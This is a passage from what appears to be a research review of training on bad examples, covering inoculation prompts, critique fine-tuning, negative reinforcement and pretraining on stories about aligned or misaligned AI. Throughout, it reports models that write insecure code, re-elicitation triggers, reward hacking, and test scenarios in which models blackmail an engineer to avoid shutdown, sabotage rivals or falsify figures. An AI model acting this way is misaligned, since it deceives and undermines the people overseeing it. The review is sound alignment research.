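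Tan and colleagues also trained models on the insecure code from the emergent misalignment experiment, adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This greatly reduced harmful answers on other subjects, while a similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not its faults had no such effect. However, the models trained with the malicious prompt still wrote highly insecure code without it. The team suggests this is because the prompt named malice and not insecure code. Wichers and colleagues reduced cheating on tests with a prompt that asked for that specific behaviour. Developers who use the method therefore have to name the exact fault, which they can't do for faults nobody has noticed.

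### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

An inoculated model can still produce the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues brought back the harmful answers with prompts such as "You are evil", and even "You write secure code" brought back some of them.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested inoculation prompts with training data that taught models to identify as Hitler. One prompt asked the model to answer personal questions as a well-known twentieth-century person might have. Inoculated models identified as Hitler 90% of the time with this prompt and never without it. Under a different inoculation prompt, inoculated models gave misaligned answers to general questions 6% of the time, compared with 11% for models without inoculation. Some apparently harmless prompts significantly raised the rate of misaligned answers, including one that used an abbreviation to ask the model to be helpful,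 honest and harmless.

A prompt can bring the trained behaviour back without closely matching the wording of the training prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared a model's internal state just before its reply with its state under the training prompt. The more similar the two states were, the more strongly the behaviour returned. This similarity predicted the return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models.

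Several results suggest that a negative instruction can have the same effect as a positive one, which is a problem for warnings. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied unsafe behaviour to an invented "quarantine" token in midtraining. A quarantine cue in the prompt later raised the misalignment rate from 0.21 to 0.51 on one set of tests. Negating the original prompt often brought out the behaviour too, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a similar finding by Ward and colleagues that statements worded like the inoculation prompt triggered misalignment even when they meant the opposite.

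Tan and colleagues saw something similar during training. Lists of numbers written by a model that loves owls can pass that preference on to another model. Training on these lists raised the share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. Telling the model in the training prompt that it hated owls prevented this increase, and so did telling it that it loved owls. Telling it that it loved birds did not, so in this case mentioning owls mattered more than the attitude toward them.

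Developers can limit the leakage by including clean examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) kept the inoculation prompt on most of the data but included 5% clean examples with ordinary prompts. On average across six experiments, this reduced how much the unwanted behaviour leaked into normal use, and varied prompts on the clean examples worked better than a single one. In one experiment, however, a single ordinary prompt made the leakage worse. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tries to fix the problem more directly by further training the inoculated model to give its normal, safe replies even when the inoculation prompt is present.

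Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. The paper also cites evidence that inoculation only partly protects against cheating in reinforcement learning.

### Why warnings and requests might differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so the wording of the frame is only one possible reason for their results.

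| Frame | Position | Text that counts toward the loss | Frame present in the test? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Around the code | Not stated, but the model learned to write the warning | The model adds it | Vulnerable code in 76.7% of outputs |
| Disclaimer | Top of each document | The document | No | The model believes plausible false claims |
| Instruction to pretend | System prompt | The conversation | No | The model does not believe the claims |
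| Request for teaching | User's message | Normally the reply | No | Insecure code, but little general misconduct |
| Request for the bad behaviour | User's message or system prompt | The reply | No | Usually less of the behaviour the prompt names |

The warning's position could explain much of the difference between Enkhbayar's result and inoculation. A model that writes its own warnings recreates the training context in every answer, so it may have learned to associate the vulnerable code with the warning without any benefit to the user. The model does not learn to write an inoculation prompt, so the prompt disappears when the developer stops supplying it. No study has compared training on the same vulnerable code with the same warning placed in the reply versus masked in the user's message.

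The position of the warning does not explain why disclaimers failed on documents, because the test questions did not repeat the disclaimers and the models still believed the claims. The more likely explanation is that a disclaimer only states that a text is false, while an instruction to pretend gives the model a reason to produce false statements in that conversation alone. This comparison concerns beliefs about facts, and a habit of writing insecure code may respond differently.

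Model size is another possible explanation. Enkhbayar used a model with 3 billion parameters, which may understand warnings less well than GPT-4o. But the disclaimers failed on a model with 70 billion parameters that could explain exactly what they meant, so better understanding alone may not help. Part of the benefit of inoculation may also not depend on what the prompt means. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that Riché and Warncke attribute some of the benefit to training under any fixed prompt and then removing that prompt.

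For the faulty database function, a request such as "show my students a query with an SQL injection" is probably safer than a "DO NOT USE" comment that the model learns to write itself. But neither gives the model practice in explaining the fault, which it would get if it were trained to write the critique.

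## Training on critiques of wrong answers

Critique fine-tuning gives a model a question and an answer that may be wrong, and trains it only to write the critique. On mathematics problems, this has worked better than training on correct answers. The explanations may not be the reason, because models also learn a good deal from wrong answers without explanations. Very little of this research concerns norms.

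### One training example

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) proposed the method. The table shows a shortened version of one of its examples, about mitosis, the division of one cell into two identical cells.

| Part | Text | Counts toward the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How does mitosis keep eukaryotes alive from one generation to the next? | No |
| Answer | It makes the new cells that an organism needs to grow, heal and replace dying cells. Some organisms reproduce asexually by mitosis. It also helps in sexual reproduction by producing eggs and sperm. | No |
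| Critique | This is mostly correct, but there is a serious error about reproduction. Eggs and sperm come from a different process, called meiosis. The points about growth, healing and replacement are right. | Yes |
| Verdict | Conclusion: wrong | Yes |

The loss covers only the critique and the verdict:

L = −Σ log p(c_t | question, answer, c_<t)

Here c_t is the token at position t of the critique. The false statement about eggs and sperm is masked, so it is in the model's context but the model is not trained to produce it. In Enkhbayar's experiment with warnings, by contrast, the model learned to write both the warning and the vulnerable code.

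The critique in this example is not quite right either. It is true of animals, but the question was about all eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), and plants do produce eggs and sperm by mitosis.

### Critique, filtering and imitation

Wang, Yue and Chen took 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational and quiz websites. About two thirds of the collection is mathematics. Language models had extracted and tidied the answers, and nobody had checked them. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote a critique of each answer. It judged about 56% of the answers correct, so fewer than half of the examples were condemned.

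For comparison, the team also trained models in the usual way, to imitate answers. They used three training sets, which contained the unchecked answers, a filtered selection that GPT-4o had judged correct, and new answers by GPT-4o. Every set had 50,000 examples. The table gives the average score on six mathematics tests, which ranged from school to olympiad problems. The models solved the test problems without writing critiques.

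| Training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Imitating unchecked answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Imitating filtered answers | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| Imitating GPT-4o's answers | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| Writing critiques | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

Critique training beat the best kind of imitation by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points. Imitating the unchecked answers nearly halved Qwen2.5-7B's score, while writing critiques of answers from the same set raised it by 11 points. Filtering out the wrong answers prevented this drop but barely improved the score.

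The critiques had an advantage over the filtered answers because they contained GPT-4o's reasoning about each problem. Imitating GPT-4o's answers is therefore the fairer comparison, and training on critiques still did better. But part of that lead arose because imitation lowered scores. On GSM8K, the set of school problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.4% before training, 77.4% after imitating GPT-4o and 88.8% after critique training. A model that never trains on a solution may keep its existing way of solving problems.

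Further experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B changed one part of the training setup at a time. When GPT-4o criticised the model's own answers instead of those from the websites, the average fell from 57.1% to 55.1%. With critiques by GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and weaker model, it fell to 52.0%, still slightly above the 50.4% from imitating the stronger model's answers. Critiques about as long as ordinary answers gave 55.2%, so the extra length of critiques explains little of their benefit. Adding 50,000 good worked solutions from another dataset lowered the average to 54.8%.

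The researchers read 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found mistakes in about a fifth. One critique approved a solution with an error in the last step of a quadratic equation. Critique training evidently still works despite a fair number of such mistakes, though the drop with the weaker teacher suggests that they do some harm.

The trained model was also poor at critiquing its own work. When the team had it check and redo its solutions, it scored 77.2% or 77.9% on one test, depending on the procedure, compared with 78.8% when it answered directly. In one case it correctly worked out that four bowls and four glasses make 16 pairs, then rejected its own reasoning. Learning to write critiques had made it better at solving problems, but the study did not show that it could reliably explain what was wrong with an answer.

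### Models that criticise themselves

*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Each model solved mathematics problems and criticised its own solutions, without a stronger teacher. The team kept only the critiques that agreed with the known answers. As a control, they trained each model on the same number of its own correct solutions.

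| Model | No further training | Own correct solutions | Own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0% | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 47.2% | 46.1% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5% | 59.1% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1% | 68.6% | 69.8% |

Averaged over three mathematics tests and one science test, scores were higher after training on critiques than after training on correct solutions in every comparison, but by at most 2.6 points. Critiques hardly helped the two smallest models. Most of the large gains in the earlier study may therefore depend on a stronger teacher, or on starting from models that had not yet learned to check their work.

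The team also reports that a larger share of the models' self-checking became effective. They measure this as the share of words signaling checking that occur in responses with correct answers. This share can rise just because a model answers more questions correctly, even if the checking contributes nothing, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the critiques.

A second stage of reinforcement learning did more, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 61.7% to 65.1%. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 10 on criteria that included whether its self-criticism was true, specific and constructive. *Double-Checker* (2025) describes a variant in which a model trains on a critique followed by a revised solution, so it also practises making the correction.

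### Whether the explanation matters

Neither team's main comparisons included a model trained on the same wrong answers followed by only "right" or "wrong", which would have isolated the effect of the explanations. The closest evidence comes from prompts. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight worked examples before each task. One of their problems is to find the number of calories in a box of four bags, if each bag holds 20 cookies of 20 calories each. The wrong solution divides by the number of bags instead of multiplying, and gets 100 rather than 1,600.

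In one version of the prompt, the models saw a wrong solution, an explanation of the mistake and the right solution. Another version left out the explanation, and a third showed only the right solution. The models then solved new problems, corrected wrong solutions or judged whether a solution was right. The version without explanations beat the one with them in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task. On average, it scored 1.9 points higher on solving problems and 2.2 points higher on correcting solutions, a task where explanations should have been especially useful.

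Prompts that included wrong solutions usually beat prompts with only right solutions, even when the team added six more right solutions to the latter to make the prompts equally long. Human judges rated the models' explanations of mistakes on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.01 after prompts that included wrong solutions with explanations, 0.98 after prompts that included wrong solutions without explanations, and 0.68 after prompts with only right solutions.

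A model that sees a wrong and a right solution together can apparently work out the explanation for itself. But these models saw the solutions only in a prompt, and Alazraki and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning would give the same result. The right solution next to each wrong one also showed the models exactly where the mistake was. A critique adds more when the wrong answer appears alone, as in the mitosis example.

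In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), Hamdan and Yuret trained one copy of a model on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and another copy on wrong answers, using no explanations. To choose an answer, they divided the first copy's probability by the second's.

One of their questions asks which of sodium, chlorine, table salt and salt water is a compound. Suppose the first copy gives table salt a probability of 0.30 and salt water 0.32, while the copy trained on mistakes gives them 0.10 and 0.40. The ratios are 3.0 and 0.8, so the combined system correctly chooses table salt, although the first copy slightly preferred salt water.

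On a test of school science, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral scored 60.0% without fine-tuning, 66.3% after training on correct answers and 81.2% when the researchers added the copy trained on wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one. Because so few examples can't have taught the model much science, Hamdan and Yuret conclude that it already had the knowledge and learned to separate true answers from plausible false ones.

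Models learned the most from plausible mistakes. The wrong answer "salt water" was more useful than a phrase from another science question, which was more useful than "is playing the piano". This fits Greene's observation that lawyers keep using condemned cases when a competent judge could repeat the error.

But even unrelated phrases raised the score to about 70%, so some of the improvement did not come from learning about mistakes. Wrong options can also share a style. On a second test, HellaSwag, the score rose from 83.2% to 96.3%, but machines wrote the wrong endings and people wrote the right ones, so a model could do well by detecting machine-written text. The method is also hard to apply to an assistant because it only ranks given answers and cannot easily generate text.

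### Lowering the probability of bad answers

Developers can also train a model directly against bad answers, by changing the sign of the training signal. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, studied the simplest form, with the loss

L = −R × p(answer)

R is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Reducing the loss therefore makes right answers more probable and wrong ones less so. (The full version averages over the tokens of the answer.)

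Suppose a model asked for a database lookup writes a faulty function 60% of the time and a safe one 40% of the time. It writes the faulty one and gets R = −1. Each probability is computed from a score. With a step size of 1, the training step lowers the faulty function's score by p(1 − p) = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and raises the safe one's by the same amount. The probabilities become about 48% and 52%, so the model is now more likely to write the safe function, although nobody has shown it one.

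With only two options, any probability one loses goes to the other. If the model instead writes the faulty function 60% of the time, a different vulnerable function 30% of the time and the safe one 10% of the time, the same step changes these figures to about 50%, 38% and 11%. Most of the lost probability goes to the other vulnerable function because each alternative's score rises in proportion to its current probability. Penalizing a bad answer therefore helps most when the model's next most likely answer is good.

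Zhu and colleagues tested this on mathematics, where a program can check each answer. Two models attempted 7,500 problems, eight times each per round. The team trained some copies only on right answers, some only on wrong ones and some on both. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved problems from two tests on one try, and at least once in 256 tries.

| Training signal | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
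|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, with the standard PPO algorithm | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training only on wrong answers almost matched PPO on MATH with one try per problem and kept the model's answers more varied, which shows in the results for 256 tries. (AIME has 30 problems, so 53.3% and 46.7% are 16 and 14 problems.) The model got no explanation of its mistakes and no right answers to imitate, but it didn't need them because it could already solve almost every MATH problem given enough tries.

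Performance fell after hundreds of training steps on wrong answers alone, but not when right answers were also given a small weight. The team worked mainly with Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics, and left open whether the method works for subjective tasks.

Similar methods can go wrong when the subject is safety. DPO, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, rewards an increase in the ratio of the better reply's probability to the worse one's, even if the better reply becomes less likely. Suppose both replies start at 30%. If the better one falls to 20% and the worse one to 5%, the ratio rises from 1 to 4, but the combined probability of all other replies rises from 40% to 75%.

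*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports cases like this. When researchers trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. They also used DPO solely to make two assistants refuse certain requests, but refusals fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for one model and from 74.4% to 33.4% for the other. For over 70% of the requests, both replies in the pair were refusals, so lowering the probability of the worse refusal also lowered that of the better one. Near misses helped Hamdan and Yuret's system choose among fixed answers, but here they reduced the safety of models that write their own replies.

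Duan, Yi and colleagues (*Negating Negatives*, 2024) tried to teach a model safety mainly from harmful replies, because many of the replies that human raters had preferred were also toxic. But they warn that only lowering the probability of harmful replies leaves a model useless. Korbak and colleagues found a similar problem with unlikelihood training, which made a model resist attacks but badly damaged its reading comprehension.

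Duan and colleagues therefore trained the model to move away from about 14,000 harmful replies and toward replies it had generated itself. They report less harmful output than with competing methods, without a loss of helpfulness. Although the only human labels were negative, the model also learned from examples of acceptable behaviour, because the team had prompted it with moral instructions to get some of its own replies.

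### The argument that prohibitions are easier to learn

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) builds a general theory on results like these. The better of two replies depends on who is asking, what they already know and how they weigh qualities such as accuracy and brevity, and Cheng argues that no finite set of comparisons can capture this. A prohibition either applies or does not, and people can check it without knowing everything else a user wants. Each new prohibition also rules out some replies and never readmits any, so a long enough list should leave only acceptable ones.

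Cheng compares this to Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a general claim, while no number of confirmations can prove it. The theory is also meant to explain why assistants flatter people. Raters comparing two replies often favour the one that agrees with them, so a model trained on their choices learns to agree. Training on a list of errors does not reward agreement in this way.

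Cheng's paper has no new experiments, and the studies it relies on support a weaker claim. Zhu and colleagues got their best overall results with some weight on right answers, and Duan and colleagues needed acceptable replies to keep the model usable. Cheng also cites Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles, as a mainly negative method. But there a model uses the principles to choose the better of two replies, so even a principle worded as a prohibition produces a preference.

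The reasoning also has gaps. A list of prohibitions can rule out some replies without making the remaining ones useful, and a model that refuses everything may break none of the rules. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone need positive training, but safety may need it too, because lowering the probability of one bad reply can raise the probability of another.

Many prohibitions also depend on context. It is unclear, for example, whether a rule against writing insecure code applies when a teacher asks for some to show a class. Lawyers who agree that Plessy was wrong still disagree about which laws its rejection rules out. Deciding what a prohibition covers can require the same judgment about context that Cheng considers impossible to specify for preferences.

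Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide a partial test in *C3AI*. They had a language model choose between pairs of replies using 185 principles, some worded positively ("most reliable") and some negatively ("least aggressive"), and compared its choices with people's. The odds of agreement were 27% higher for positive principles. This difference is modest. If the model agreed with people 55% of the time using negative principles, it would agree about 61% of the time using positive ones.

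The results after training were nearly the reverse. The team fine-tuned a model using 58 principles from Anthropic's list, and a judge model compared its replies with the original model's on each principle. Eight of the ten principles on which the trained model did best were negative, and eight of the ten on which it did worst were positive.

This supports Cheng's view that models learn prohibitions more easily, but there are other possible explanations. The negative principles tended to be specific, such as avoiding medical advice, while many positive ones were as broad as respecting human rights. The training conversations were also all about avoiding harm, which would make a model more cautious and perhaps less friendly however the principles were worded. One of the two negative principles near the bottom, on ethical sensitivity, had the worst result of all 58. The experiment suggests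 that models learn narrow rules more easily than broad ones, and that following a rule does not necessarily produce the replies people prefer.

### From mathematics to contested norms

Most of the successful methods need an answer key at some point. Zhu and colleagues used one to decide which answers to penalise, and Wang, Song and colleagues used one to discard bad critiques. There is no answer key for moral questions such as whether a joke is demeaning. A developer could have a strong model judge these instead, but GPT-4o made mistakes in about a fifth of its critiques on a mostly mathematical dataset, and people would find it harder to agree on which moral critiques were mistaken. *Critique-RL* (2025) notes that even the best models of the time struggled to criticise answers without an outside check.

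*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) deals with open-ended writing, which also lacks an answer key. Three students compared some of the results. The researchers had removed unsafe requests from their data, so the work does not show whether critiques teach a model to avoid harm. They warn that revising text with critiques could also make undesirable text more fluent and persuasive.

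Explanations may still matter more for norms than for mathematics. A model that is shown both 100 and 1,600 as answers to the cookie problem can work out the mistake, because arithmetic allows only one correct result. The verdict on Plessy fits more than one rule, so a model would need a critique to learn which rule to apply.

The experiment by Lu and colleagues with critiques of unsafe drafts addresses the question more directly than any of the mathematics studies, but it did not separate the effect of the critiques from that of the drafts. Insecure code would allow a cleaner test. A team could train separate models on the same faulty functions, followed by a critique for one model, a bare verdict for another and a corrected version for a third, and compute the loss only on the added text. The team could then attack the code each model writes to check whether it is secure, whereas most norms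 have no comparably objective test.

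## Examples of good conduct and the reasons for it

Labels, warnings, critiques and rewriting all start from bad text, but a developer can also write new documents in which an AI system behaves well for stated reasons. The developer can add these to the training data whatever it does with the bad text. One research team found that such documents reduced misconduct much more than filtering did. Anthropic found that examples of good conduct worked far better when they included more moral reasoning. But neither team trained a model on the same examples with only the reasons removed. Anthropic has also since warned that such training often changes behaviour only in narrow contexts.

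### Pretraining on stories of well-behaved AI

Web text about AI includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. A model may learn from this text how AIs behave, and then behave that way when a prompt identifies it as an AI. Tice and colleagues tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI.

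Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 multiple-choice questions used to measure conduct, drawing on published material on AI safety. In one question, the model is designing its successor, and can make it follow the developers' goals or only appear to follow them while secretly serving the model's own. Every question has one aligned and one misaligned answer, and the misaligned one usually offers some advantage, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down.

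For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI makes the good choice and about as many in which it makes the bad one. The documents took the form of research papers, news reports, lectures and fiction, and made up about 1% of a model's training text. The other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, had no such documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before any post-training.

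| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned examples | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned examples | 9% | 6% |

The aligned examples helped almost as much on the textbook questions, so the model had not simply memorised answers. The textbook questions are a weaker test of whether the lesson carries over to new subjects, because both sets are largely about deception, seeking power and resisting oversight.

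Random guessing scores 50%, so the unfiltered model barely favoured the aligned answers. It was also the most prone to picking an answer by its position. The team asked every question with the answers in both orders, so this habit pushes a score toward 50%. Some of the difference between this model and the others may therefore reflect position bias rather than how the models were inclined to act.

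The questions have fairly obvious answers for a strong model. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A small model could improve its score by becoming more inclined to behave well, or just by getting better at recognizing the good answer.

A few of the official answers are debatable. In one question, the model has confidential instructions and a user asks whether hidden instructions are influencing its replies. The official answer is to tell the user about them, but GPT-5.2 kept them confidential. About 2,800 documents defend the official answer to each article question, so a debatable judgment by the model that wrote the questions can become a large part of what the new model learns.

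### The critique inside a good example

The team told the document writers to explain why the AI acted as it did and why it rejected the alternative. In one document, an AI reviews code written by another AI and finds a subtle vulnerability. Reporting it will trigger an audit, which could bring the reviewer under closer supervision. The reviewer reports it anyway, because passing the code as safe would be deceptive and could let intruders into a data centre. In a science fiction passage, an AI that has escaped human control considers striking first against the people who might delete it, and realises that this would lead to perpetual conflict.

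These documents therefore contain some critique, much like the moral education articles that Maini and colleagues used. They explain what is wrong with a bad action without showing it in detail. For example, the code review document contains no vulnerable code, so it gives a model no practice writing it.

Tice and colleagues think this helps explain why adding good examples worked better than filtering. The filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about AI systems in difficult situations, while the other model's data included examples of AI systems that considered a harmful action and rejected it. However, the comparison favours the good examples, because the team wrote them for the article questions, while the filter removed text about AI in general.

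The documents about misaligned AI came from the same instructions with the two options swapped. They explain why the AI behaved badly and why it rejected the good option, so they are closer to arguments for misconduct than to condemned examples. Both kinds of document give reasons, so comparing them shows the combined effect of the conduct and its defence, but not how much the reasons contribute. To measure that, the team would need a third set of documents in which the AI behaves well and nobody explains why.

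### Removing text about AI

The filter deleted any document that contained certain terms, such as "OpenAI", "large language models" or the name of a fictional computer like HAL 9000. It also deleted documents that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative word such as "dangerous". The team designed the filter to catch all 230 hand-labelled examples of AI in conflict with people. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which the team replaced with repeats of other documents.

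This filtering removed criticism of AI along with stories about bad AI. One deleted article described six types of AI that its author thought ethical developers should avoid. Another reported on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI and mentioned a robot that finds land mines.

When the team circulated a draft online, a reader objected that such a filter deletes most of the information about which AI actions people consider bad. The reader's example was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training without properly doing the task. A model that has never read about reward hacking may try it less often at first. But if faulty scoring eventually rewards it for cheating, it will not know why developers object, and may draw worse conclusions about how to behave in general.

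One of the researchers replied that they did not expect to recommend deleting text about AI and preferred to add good examples. They worried that deletion would leave models with a poor understanding of AI, which would make them less useful for safety research and for advising governments. The published paper still supports filtering some text, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

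A personality test offers some support for the objection. Before post-training, the filtered model chose more manipulative, narcissistic and callous answers than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned too little about how an AI should behave and that its answers were closer to chance. Nobody has tested the reader's prediction about reward hacking on these models.

Filtering also added little once the good examples were in the corpus. The misaligned rate on the article questions was 4.2% with both filtering and good examples, and 9.2% with good examples alone. After post-training, the model with both did slightly worse than the model with good examples alone when there was no system prompt (15.6% against 13.2%), and slightly better when a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless (7.3% against 9.3%).

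### Bad examples early and late

The team post-trained every model on the same conversations and preference pairs from Olmo 3. They also trained models with the new documents added only late, either during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens of training after it. The table gives the rates on the article questions after post-training, with no system prompt.

| Documents added | When | Before post-training | After post-training |
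|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned | After midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned | After midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Surprisingly, the model that read about misaligned AI throughout training started out slightly worse than the unfiltered model but finished better. It also did better on the textbook questions (19.0% against 29.2%). Tice and colleagues connect this to Li and colleagues' finding that toxic text in pretraining can make toxicity easier to reduce later. The result would fit a model that had learned to tell aligned conduct from misaligned conduct and then learned from post-training which to choose.

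When the same documents came only near the end, they made the final model worse than the unfiltered one. The difference could be due to timing or to quantity, because the models given the documents late were trained on less than a tenth as many tokens of them. The model trained on misaligned documents throughout became much better behaved early in midtraining, although the share of those documents had not changed, and the team could not explain why.

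The team trained only one model for each mixture, so some of these differences could be chance variation between training runs. The unfiltered model was also a continuation of one that O'Brien and colleagues had already trained. This evidence is too weak to justify adding stories about scheming AI to a corpus. But it is a reason to doubt that deleting all such stories would make a finished assistant safer, since filtering improved the post-trained model by only about four points.

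The benefit of good examples lasted better. The model trained on them throughout finished at 13.2%, about 22 points below the unfiltered model, although its rate rose slightly during post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch in subject, because the safety data in post-training was mostly about toxicity and dangerous requests, while the new documents were about AI systems deceiving people or seeking power.

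The team also tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 itself, which had learned from far more text and had reinforcement learning as well, but had seen none of these documents. It chose the misaligned answer 15.2% of the time, so extra documents may matter less for a model that has had more ordinary training.

### Where the good examples failed

Training on good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment. The team fine-tuned each of the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, and all of them began to give harmful answers on other subjects. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model trained on good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

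Harmless fine-tuning did less damage. After about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models kept roughly the rates they had reached in post-training. But the team's earlier draft, based on fewer synthetic documents and less harmless fine-tuning, reported that the unfiltered model and the one trained on bad examples returned to how they had behaved before post-training. The later experiment was larger, but the disagreement makes it hard to say how durable post-training is without good examples.

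The models trained on good examples also scored slightly lower on general ability. Across seven tests, the unfiltered model averaged 49%, the models that had good examples late in training averaged 47%, and the model that had them throughout averaged 45%. The drop varied by test, and on one that measures common sense about physical objects, the score fell from 66% to 55% when the examples came throughout. Training another copy of each model would show how much of this is chance, but the team estimates that each copy would cost about $35,000.

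Fiction reduced misaligned answers far less than the main documents, which were written for the questions. The team tried thousands of out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. The researchers point out that stories spend many words on plot and scenery, and that the main documents closely resembled the test. If that resemblance explains the difference, part of the drop from 45% to 9% depends on knowing in advance which situations to write about.

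### Showing Claude its reasons

Anthropic had the opposite experience with fiction, in a study that also tested the effect of giving reasons more directly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model handles email at an organisation where an employee, Kyle, is about to shut the model down. The emails reveal that Kyle is having an affair, and some models threatened to expose it. Two other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

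The researchers began by training Claude Sonnet 4 on situations much like the tests. They generated about 10,000 transcripts of the model's own behaviour and used another language model to filter out any in which the assistant misbehaved. Although every remaining transcript showed good conduct, training on them only reduced the average rate of misconduct on the three tests from 22% to 15%.

They then changed the instructions they gave the assistant while generating its responses. In the most effective version, they told it to think carefully about the role of AI in the world, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training and again discarded any transcript in which the assistant misbehaved. The assistant made acceptable choices in both datasets, but it deliberated more about ethics in the new one.

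| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| Good conduct in test-like situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical deliberation | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical deliberation | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Two printed transcripts, one without the extra instructions and one with them, show the difference. In the first, an AI that diagnoses damage to fishing boats could sabotage a competing system. It refuses because sabotage would compromise its integrity, but it reasons mostly about safety, speed and the contest with its rival. In the second, an AI could falsify performance figures to protect itself. It explains that this would be dishonest, says the performance measure is unfair to it, and decides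 to object through proper channels.

The drop from 15% to 3% is good evidence that the content of a response matters, not just the choice it ends in. Repeating some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set gave similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the drop. But the instructions also asked for honesty, deference and respect for rules, so the new responses may have been more cautious and open as well as better reasoned. The study does not separate the effects of these qualities.

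### Practice in giving advice

In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. In one conversation, a security engineer for an electricity grid asks whether to let automated defences act on a larger share of the network without human approval. Attackers have been exploiting the delay while the defences wait for approval, but an earlier automated response cut off power to 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to choose a threshold, explains why the earlier accident matters and suggests ways to speed up human decisions.

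This format resembles critique fine-tuning, with the user's risky or improper proposal in place of the wrong answer. But the assistant also had to find an acceptable alternative, which a critique does not have to do.

The model did as well on the three tests after training on 3 million tokens of this advice as it did after training on 85 million tokens of test-like situations. It also did better on a separate automated audit of misconduct. The audit result matters more than the saving in data, because training on situations like the test may stop misconduct there without changing how the model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to be an example. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like situations brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

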